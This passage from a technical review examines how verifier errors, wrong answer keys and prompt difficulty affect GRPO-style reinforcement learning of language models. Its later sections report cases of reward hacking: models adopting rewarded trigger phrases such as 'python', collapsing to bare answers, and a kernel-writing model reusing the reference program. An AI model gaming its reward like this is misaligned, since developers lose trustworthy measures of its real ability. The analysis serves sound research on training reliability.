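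If a correct and an incorrect attempt in the same group both earn a reward, they get the same advantage. Scaling therefore cannot make the rewards on a hard prompt less reliable, but it gives that prompt more weight relative to the others in the batch. Suppose a batch contains only prompts with p = 0.5 and prompts with p = 0.01, and the verifier has the same 2% false-positive rate as before. The table shows the share of total positive weight that goes to incorrect attempts.

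| Prompts with p = 0.01 | Every reward counts equally | Reward minus group mean | Full GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the batch | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| 90% | 24% | 35% | 40% |

Selection matters more than scaling here. Raising the share of hard prompts in a batch from 10% to 90% increases the share of wrong reinforcement about thirteenfold, while replacing equal weights with the full GRPO advantage less than doubles it in every row. A developer worried about false positives on hard prompts would gain more from sampling fewer very hard prompts than from changing the advantage formula.

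The example is extreme, because a success rate of 0.01 is very low. At p = 0.2, the same verifier's rewards are 93% reliable.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The division can do more damage when rewards are scores on a continuous scale. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain this by splitting each reward into the response's true quality and some random noise:

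reward = quality + noise

variance of rewards ≈ variance of quality + variance of noise

Suppose a model writes eight equally good replies to a request, and a reward model mistakenly gives them scores that differ by about 0.01. Dividing by the scores' standard deviation raises the typical advantage to about 1, so the group has as much weight in training as one in which some replies really are much better than others. Without the division, the advantages would stay near 0.01 and the group would barely affect the model.

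Li and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 requests from real users, using a learned reward model as the grader. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4o judged the replies, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of a second benchmark. The replies also became slightly more varied. The same change had little effect for mathematics problems with exact rewards of 1 and 0.

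Li and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since the mathematics rewards had almost none. Another, simpler reason is that dividing by the standard deviation can change the weights less when rewards are only 1 or 0. In a group of eight containing both rewards, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.5. Continuous scores can be arbitrarily close together, so the factor has no such limit. The mathematics result therefore does not show whether the division does harm when a verifier that gives 1 or 0 makes mistakes. Any harm should be modest in groups of eight, but the factor can reach about 4 in groups of 64.

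Some algorithms omit the division with no obvious loss in performance. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the chance of success on each prompt and uses the reward minus this prediction as the advantage, which can never exceed 1. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 48.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.1% for GRPO, and 58.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.4%. SPPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the division.

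### A limit on what a low-variance prompt can do

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a limit that shows what the division removes. They train agents that act over many turns, and their bound applies to advantages that subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation:

length of the gradient from one prompt ≤ C × √(variance of its rewards)

This limit, like LILO's limit on the improvement from one step, follows from the gradient being an average of advantages times directions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of the advantages is the standard deviation of the rewards, and that of the directions is C. Improvement grows with the square of the gradient's length, so LILO's limit is proportional to the variance of the rewards rather than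 their standard deviation.

When only one response in a group of eight is rewarded, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. If C is the same for both groups, a single mistaken reward can therefore produce at most about two thirds of the largest gradient that an evenly split group allows. Once the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the root-mean-square advantage is 1 in every mixed group and the limit on the gradient is C, so a group whose only reward is a mistake can move the model as far as any other mixed group.

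The bound does not distinguish variance in the quality of the attempts from variance in the grading. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use variance as a measure of signal, for a reason that has little to do with labels. Training objectives often include terms that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its output varied. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the gradient from the task rose steadily with variance, while the gradient from these other terms did not change. The other terms therefore dominated the update on low-variance prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that this leads agents towards stock reasoning that reads well but hardly depends on the problem.

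To test whether high-variance prompts are better for training, they sorted prompts from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, into four quarters by variance at each step and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles. The others solved 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, in order of decreasing variance. Their filter keeps the highest-variance prompts until these account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. It improved average success in every combination of model and algorithm they tried. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the average over four tasks rose from 67.6% to 74.5%.

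Another of their experiments comes closer to the problem of bad grades. In FrozenLake, an agent has to cross a slippery grid where its moves can send it in an unintended direction. Like grading errors, this randomness makes rewards vary for reasons unrelated to what the agent did. Wang and colleagues varied the randomness from 0% to 100%. The filter gave a clear advantage up to 50%, but the advantage disappeared at 80% and above, where luck had too much influence on the rewards.

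The extra randomness in that experiment applied to every prompt, so it made the ranking less informative without making the filter favour particular prompts. Grading faults such as flaky tests usually affect some prompts more than others and can make the filter favour those prompts, so the FrozenLake results may understate the risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on variance being a reliable signal, and warn that a capable model could learn to inflate the variance of its own rewards to influence the selection.

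### Training on one problem at a time

*RAGEN-2* found that low-variance prompts taught an agent little. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that some hard prompts even damage the model. The researchers sampled eight attempts at each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard based on the results. They then trained three models with GRPO on different parts of the collection. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

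| Model | Before training | All problems | Medium | Hard (no success in eight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

For both Qwen models, a combination of easy and medium problems did best and beat the full set. The exact make-up of these categories is unclear, because the paper defines medium in one place as every problem solved at least once and in another as the problems solved at least once but not every time. The medium problems beat the full set by less than a point for each model, which could be chance. The results show more clearly that leaving out the hard problems did no harm. Training only on hard problems was almost useless, and two of the models ended slightly worse than they began. Most groups of answers to such problems receive no reward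 at all, which is enough to explain this poor result without grading mistakes.

The researchers then picked ten problems from each group and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each problem alone. Before this training, the model scored 64.0% on MATH-500, a standard test set. The table shows its accuracy after training on a single problem.

| Training problem | Worst run | Mean of ten runs | Best run |
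|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Medium | 64.6 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Hard | 48.0 | 63.5 | 71.4 |

Every run that trained on a single easy or medium problem improved the model. The hard problems had much less predictable effects. Three of them never earned a reward, and accuracy in those runs stayed within about a point of where it started. Another earned a reward on 43% of its attempts at the beginning of the run, so it had either been misclassified by chance or quickly become manageable, and it gave the best result of the ten hard problems. In the remaining six runs, reward on the training problem rose from almost none to almost full. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to between 66% and 70% in three of these runs and fell to between 48% and 62% in the other three, so the reward alone could not be used to tell which runs were going wrong.

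One harmful run used a geometry problem whose answer is 40. The model earned a reward for writing the boxed number with no working. GRPO reinforced this, and the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, mostly in the first 20. Accuracy on MATH-500 then fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, and on AMC, another set of competition problems, from 39.8% to 25.3%. Response length dropped before accuracy did, so the researchers recommend watching it as an early sign of trouble. They describe the collapse as consistent with reward hacking.

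However, the answer of 40 was correct, so the verifier made no mistake by the usual standard of RLVR. The run is better evidence for what happens after a rare reward than for how often such rewards are wrong. Training on one problem also exaggerates the effect, because the model can memorise the answer. In an ordinary batch, a model that memorised one answer and stopped working problems out would lose reward on most of the others.

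Other harmful problems did involve bad grading. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of them cost $1.50 each, the other five cost $5.50 more each, and the task is to find his total spending. The pills cost $41 a day, so the answer is $574, but the answer key has 41. A correct attempt therefore gets no reward, while one that forgets to multiply by 14 is marked correct. If one attempt in eight makes that mistake and the other seven are correct, the wrong attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the correct ones get −0.38 each. In another example, the model wrote the price of some eggs sometimes as 18 and sometimes as 18.00. These are selected examples, so they do not show what share of the harmful problems had faulty keys or checkers.

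### Why hard problems did best elsewhere

These results seem to contradict Pikus and colleagues, who found that the hardest tenth of GSM8K gave the largest gains. The main difference is how the studies defined a hard problem. In the MATH experiments, it was one the model had failed in all eight attempts, whereas the model could solve many of the problems Pikus and colleagues called hard.

Measurements from the same study support this explanation. Across models and selection rules, the share of training steps with mixed rewards correlated strongly with the improvement in accuracy (R² = 0.66). Llama-3.1-8B, another model in the study, was much weaker at GSM8K before training. Even the easiest tenth of the problems gave it mixed rewards in 21% of steps, and the advantage of choosing hard problems nearly disappeared. It gained 40.3 points when trained on the hardest tenth, 39.4 on a random tenth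 and 36.5 on the easiest.

In a further test, they trained Qwen3-4B only on the GSM8K problems that it had solved less than 25% of the time. It reached 84%, compared with 77% after training on the whole set and 70% after training on the remaining problems. Training on moderately hard problems thus helped more than training on the full set, whereas in the MATH experiments, training on problems without a single success made two of the three models worse.

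This fits the calculation about reliability. With a 2% false-positive rate, nearly all rewards are correct on a problem the model solves one time in five, and the model still has plenty to learn from it. On a problem it solves one time in a hundred, most rewards are false and most groups get no reward at all. The same rule favouring low pass rates can therefore help on one dataset and do harm on another. Neither study repeated its training with corrected keys, so neither measured how much of its result was due to grading mistakes.

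### Amplifying rare successes on purpose

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) see the large advantage of a lone reward as useful. In *Beyond Variance*, they argue that a rare success on a hard problem is the clearest available example of what the model should do, and that a rare failure on an easy problem is the clearest example of what it should avoid. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two problems, one it solved about one time in eight and one it solved about seven times in eight. For comparison, they also trained it on the two problems whose past accuracy had varied most, and on a set of 1,209 problems.

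Weighted GRPO gives a reward of +1 for a success and a penalty of adjustable size for a failure. Like standard GRPO, it then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of AIME 2025 problems solved within eight tries and the percentage of MATH500 problems solved on the first try.

| Training problems | Algorithm | AIME 2025, eight tries | MATH500, one try |
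|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.5 | 45.8 |
| Two with high variance | GRPO | 16.8 | 67.5 |
| One hard, one easy | GRPO | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| One hard, one easy | Weighted GRPO | 22.2 | 65.6 |
| 1,209 problems | GRPO | 25.2 | 76.2 |

Most of the improvement that Pang and colleagues emphasise on AIME, from 16.8% to 22.2%, is due to the comparison run's poor score, since the untrained model already scored 21.5%. The gain on MATH500 is more convincing. Training on only two problems raised the score by almost 20 points over the untrained model, though the high-variance pair gained slightly more.

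It is also doubtful that the weighting caused the gains. GRPO's scaling cancels the size of the penalty almost exactly, just as it cancels DAPO's choice of +1 and −1. Pang and colleagues derive this themselves and say the penalty matters mainly through the small constant in the denominator. Weighted GRPO should therefore behave almost like ordinary GRPO on the same two problems, yet the two methods scored 22.2% and 16.3% on AIME. Random variation or some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

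The experiment still shows that a model can train repeatedly on a rare success without collapsing, although the single geometry problem might have given reason to doubt this. The easy problem in each batch may be one reason. Most attempts at it succeed, and any that fail receive a heavy penalty, so a model that stopped reasoning would probably lose reward on that problem.

Pang and colleagues relied on exact answer checking and did not test the effect of wrong grades. Their design would be unusually sensitive to them because the same two problems appear in every update. If the hard problem had a wrong key, a lone reward in a group would go to a wrong answer, giving it an advantage of about 2.65. If the checker occasionally rejected a correct answer to the easy problem because of its format, that answer would get an advantage of about −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

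## What random grading errors and wrong answer keys do to training

Several research groups have corrupted rewards on purpose, or corrected them by hand, to measure how bad grading affects training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's training questions, and its best score on a mathematics benchmark fell by less than four points. Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys lowered scores on the same benchmark by nine points, and that ordinary human mistakes in a database dataset lowered scores by up to twelve. The results differ largely because the studies tested different kinds of error. Random errors partly cancel out over a training run, whereas a wrong answer key pushes the model in the same direction every time the prompt comes up.

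### How much signal random errors leave

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so that ρ+ and ρ− are the same for every attempt. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ−, and an incorrect one earns ρ+. The model can learn only from the difference:

J = (1 − ρ−) − ρ+ = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose rewards don't depend on correctness, and negative for one that rewards incorrect attempts more often than correct ones. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and incorrect attempts from 1 to J, and subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change that gap. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, J is 0.6.

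GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. If p is the true success rate, the expected pass rate is q = ρ+ + Jp, and in a large group

average advantage of correct attempts − average advantage of incorrect attempts = J / √(q(1 − q))

*Rate or Fate?* uses this gap to predict the course of training. In its simplest version, a model chooses between a right answer and a wrong one:

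change in p per step ≈ learning rate × gap × [p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the model learns from the contrast between correct and incorrect attempts, so it needs both. The other appears because a change in the model's internal scores moves a probability most when that probability is near one half. Neither factor can be negative, so the success rate rises towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is zero, the success rate has no systematic tendency to move. As long as J is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not the final success rate. The paper estimates that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with perfect grades.

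To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the verdicts on its attempts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate ρ+ | False-negative rate ρ− | J | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
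| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, but the last drop is larger than predicted, since a J of −0.1 should change the model more slowly than a J of 0.3. The researchers suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses that run past the length limit and score zero, which would add false negatives and push J down further. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would eventually have caught up.

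In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, so J alone does not determine the harm. The formula for the gap gives a reason. At a success rate of 13%, the gap is about 1.55 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives, because false positives greatly increase the spread of the rewards. On a prompt that the model solves 87% of the time, the two figures swap. False positives are therefore more harmful on hard prompts, and false negatives on easy ones.

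The prediction that noise only slows learning also assumes there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, training on noisy rewards settles at a lower success rate than training on clean ones, however long it runs. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and noise weakens the reward signal that opposes it. The gap depends on the size of the penalty, β. For a prompt with an initial success rate of 20% and a verifier that misgrades 20% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the paper's formula gives a final success rate of 45% with noisy rewards and 68% with clean ones when β is 1. When β is 0.1, both figures are above 99.9%.

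Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Those runs lasted a fixed number of passes and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about six points, so the noise may not have caused the whole drop.

### Flipping whole groups and flipping single attempts

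Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. In some runs, they chose a share of the questions and flipped the reward for every attempt at them. The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, training failed, as the theory predicts for a J of zero.

The rise from 5% to 72% understates the harm done by the noise, because most of that rise did not depend on correct grading. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and gave the model a fortieth of a point for each of 40 phrases it used, such as "we know that". This model reached 70.21%, though its score later fell as it kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space. Training with correct grades scored only about 5.6 points higher than rewarding phrases, and flipping the grades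 on 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those points.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. With probability f, they reversed every test result for every attempt in a group. This flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times its value without grading errors. J also equals 1 − 2f.

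The researchers averaged scores from two evaluations late in training. With clean rewards, Qwen3 8B scored 89.0 out of 100, where 100 means passing every test. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two. The runs varied enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. The model's best scores fell by 8 points with 40% of groups flipped and by 30 points with 50% flipped. Even at 50%, it scored higher than before training, probably because a penalty for failing to produce a code block was never flipped.

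The same experimenters also flipped the rewards for single attempts, which did more damage than flipping them for the whole group of attempts at a question. With an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with single attempts flipped and 0.891 with whole groups flipped, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern, although most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and chose to flip whole groups because they thought flipping single attempts would merely slow training.

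J is 0.8 in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, but dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of it. Reversing a whole group leaves the spread of its rewards unchanged, whereas flipping single attempts adds false rewards to groups that would otherwise have had few. The table shows how much of the clean gap between correct and incorrect attempts remains when 10% of the rewards are flipped, assuming large groups and rewards of 1 or 0.

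| True success rate | Whole groups flipped | Single attempts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 26% |

GRPO gives a rare success on a hard prompt a large advantage. Random errors remove much of that advantage because they also reward some failed attempts in the group. These errors weaken the training signal most on the hardest prompts and least on uncertain ones, so a rule that favours the hardest prompts would lose more of the signal than one that favours uncertain prompts.

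No real verifier makes errors in the pure form used in these experiments. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the flipped tests with language models acting as judges, which predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones.

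### Answer keys that stay wrong

Training can tolerate random flips because the experimenters redraw them on each pass. A question with a reversed reward in one pass will usually have the right reward in the next, and at a flip rate of 40%, correct rewards still outnumber reversed ones by three to two.

On a prompt with a wrong answer key, ρ− is 1, so J is −ρ+. Suppose the model gives the right answer half the time and the key's wrong answer 20% of the time. Then 40% of its incorrect attempts earn a reward, J is −0.4, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer for as long as it uses the prompt. A dataset can contain many such prompts even if its average J is well above zero. Their effect on test scores depends on whether the model memorises isolated wrong answers or learns habits that it also uses on other problems.

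Zhu and Kang started from a dataset that other researchers had used to argue that wrong labels hardly matter. It contained mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly incorrect answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

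They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. A checking program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposed errors with those lists. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. A final hand check of 100 samples found no mistakes by the judge.

After GRPO training on this cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC than after training on correct answers. The earlier research had put the MATH-500 gap at no more than five points. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

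The nine-point loss is roughly the whole value of correct grading in this experiment, because a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did as well as the model trained on entirely wrong keys, or slightly better. The wrong keys also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Given several tries at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its responses were 5–24% shorter than those of the model trained on correct keys, with the largest reductions on the difficult AIME problems.

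These keys were unusually easy to match because they came from the model itself. The average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation loop, in which training strengthens mistakes the model already tends to make.

Keys that the model rarely matches also did harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The theory predicts almost no change, because J should be close to zero on such prompts. Accuracy may have fallen because a lucky match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, and this dataset had no correctly graded prompts to counteract what the model learned from such matches. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation, and the result may not apply to a dataset in which only a few keys are wrong.

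### Real mistakes in a database dataset

Experiments with synthetic errors don't show how much harm ordinary human mistakes do. To find out, Zhu and Kang took 600 random training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which the model must turn an English question into an SQL database query. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty example and another checked it. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%.

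Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected examples. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The test set also contained errors, so Zhu and Kang used a version in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 questions.

This is the most realistic of these experiments, because it compares the same examples before and after repair and includes errors caused by ambiguity. However, the models went through the 600 examples ten times, which gave them more chances to memorise wrong queries than a large dataset would. Some of the gain may come from learning conventions that the two sets of corrections share, such as how to interpret a vague question. The 62% error rate is also much higher than developers should expect in a carefully prepared dataset.

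### Why some models tolerate wrong keys

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, introduced nearly the same kind of error as Zhu and Kang but found milder effects. They sampled 16 attempts at each problem and kept the problems that the model solved at least once but not every time. For a chosen share of these, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer.

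With up to 30% of the answer keys wrong, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with clean keys. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the keys wrong. Once half of the keys were wrong, Llama models did worse in both subjects, and a Qwen model did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

The results differ from Zhu and Kang's partly because Rahman and colleagues emphasise whether the model still improved, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of clean training. A Qwen model can improve and still fall short, because it gains so much from learning to present its answers properly. The selection of problems may also have helped, since every correctly labelled prompt in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was one the model could sometimes solve.

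They attribute the weaker models' results to memorising answers. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answer keys, so the model fitted wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. Its reasoning also often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was correct.

To test this explanation, they continued the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning with 70% of the answer keys wrong now improved the model, but had not helped the standard instruction-tuned version. When they fine-tuned on the same problems with only the final solutions, the gains were modest. Developers therefore cannot safely assume that the amount of noise training tolerates for one model and subject will hold for another.

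### How far the kind of error explains the results

Gupta and Joshi argue that distinguishing between kinds of error resolves most of the apparent contradictions. Random errors mostly delay learning. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, while errors that it can learn to trigger stop progress or cause collapse. On this view, Lv and colleagues and Zhu and Kang are both right, because Lv and colleagues studied random flips, while Zhu and Kang studied persistent wrong keys that matched the model's own mistakes.

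Naturally occurring errors fit the middle category. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the weak original tests of MBPP raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the model was apparently not learning to produce them. In another study they cite, correcting a rule-based mathematics checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

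The classification leaves some results unexplained. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Rahman and colleagues found large differences between models with the same kind of wrong key. Flipping single attempts had different effects from flipping whole groups, although both are random. The kind of error predicts the effect on training better than the error rate alone, but the model and the training settings also matter.

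It is also unclear whether developers should work harder to avoid false positives than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi list Plesner and colleagues as favouring a focus on false positives, but the revised version of that study no longer supports this. In its experiment with unequal error rates, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the formatting penalty, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse.

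### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve even when its rewards contain no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. J is zero for a random reward, so the theory predicts no systematic gain, and *Rate or Fate?* found almost none in its own experiment. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

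Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first, from *Spurious Rewards*, is that GRPO is biased towards strengthening the model's existing habits, whatever the reward. Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions as Python-like code without running it. This habit is associated with higher accuracy, and random rewards made it more common.

A second group attributes the gains to contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the bias in GRPO is too small to explain the gains. It also finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to those models' general strength. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and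 settings.

The dispute affects most of the evidence on noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. If such a model can gain 20 points from random rewards, a high score after training on noisy ones is weak evidence that it tolerated the noise. Comparing the result with training on random or format-only rewards is more informative, as is testing on a benchmark the model cannot have memorised. Zhu and Kang did both, which makes their finding that noise does real damage more convincing than the raw scores in studies that found models tolerated it.

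### DAPO with half of the keys wrong

Only one of these experiments directly compares training with and without a form of prioritization. Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong answer keys in equal parts and tried five alternatives to GRPO. Two of them, DAPO and TIS, use dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all the same. None of the five beat GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys. Another of the five, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so removing that part of the scaling did not protect the model either.

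Discarding uniform groups thus neither filtered out the wrong keys nor made them noticeably more harmful. Both results are to be expected. Dynamic sampling does not change the balance between sound and flawed prompts in each update, and it could not have removed many wrong keys here because the keys were answers the model tends to give. If a model gives the key's wrong answer 20% of the time, 97% of groups of 16 responses have mixed rewards and pass the filter. Even at 5%, more than half of them do.

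The comparison is therefore weak evidence about stronger forms of prioritization, which can change the balance between sound and flawed prompts. DAPO also differs from GRPO in its limits on updates and its penalty for long responses. These differences could hide a small effect of the filter in either direction.

Zhu and Kang set the overall share of wrong keys and did not vary it with prompt difficulty. Rahman and colleagues selected prompts using the correct keys and corrupted the keys afterwards, so the errors could not influence the selection. But a developer with a faulty dataset has to select prompts using the faulty keys, which can make easy problems look hard.

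A direct test would be to corrupt the same number of answer keys in two copies of a dataset, spreading the errors evenly in one and placing them mostly on hard prompts in the other, and then train on each copy with and without prioritization. None of these experiments did this.

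## Whether favouring hard prompts speeds up reward hacking

The wrong answer keys in those experiments lowered accuracy, but most of them didn't reward a behaviour that the model could reuse on other prompts, which hacking requires. Favouring hard prompts could make hacking start earlier by selecting more prompts with exploitable errors, or simply because honest attempts at hard prompts seldom earn a reward, which leaves a hack with little competition. Most of the available evidence concerns the second explanation.

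### Which rewarded habits take over

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on decimal sums for 500 steps, with four attempts per prompt, and gave the verifier a different fault in each run. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model then solved on the first try.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No faults | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards half of the incorrect attempts at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
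| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rewards any attempt containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any attempt containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random rewards and the rejected format mostly delayed learning. Accuracy collapsed with "python", but with "Certainly" it rose and then levelled off. Once almost every attempt contained the word "Certainly" and so earned a reward, few differences in reward remained to learn from.

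The two words had different effects because the models adopted the style of answer in which each word tends to appear, rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary solution. "Certainly" usually opens a normal worked solution, whereas "Python" came with code that the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to the attempts containing a trigger. In a group with three correct and five incorrect attempts, a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and an incorrect one −0.77. The trigger's conditional advantage is then 0.60 if it appears in two correct attempts and one incorrect attempt, and −0.77 if it appears only in incorrect attempts.

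They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

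Phrases associated with correct work spread and led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at the start. Phrases associated with incorrect work led to collapse if they were common but faded if they were rare, because honest solutions earned rewards more often. In the "reason step by" run, the model began to repeat the prompt instead of giving a final answer. All the phrases started at frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment does not cover hacks that a model tries once in a thousand attempts.

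Training can reinforce a hack only if the model produces it. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", which the faulty verifier rewarded, during training, and it learned as if the verifier had no fault. A hack also spreads less when the verifier rewards it less reliably. When the verifier rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not learn the hack, and training worked almost as well as with correct grading.

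These results suggest one way hard prompts could matter. If a model never solves a prompt honestly, a perfect verifier would give every attempt the same score, so the conditional advantage of any trigger on that prompt is zero. Training on that prompt would then not penalise even a habit that ruins honest work. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, because they used one mix of difficulties, chosen so that the models would start with about 20% of answers correct.

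### When honest attempts seldom earn a reward

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, report what may be a case of this. They trained models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on graphics processors. A kernel scored zero if it gave wrong results, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often reused the reference program in some form instead of writing its own kernel.

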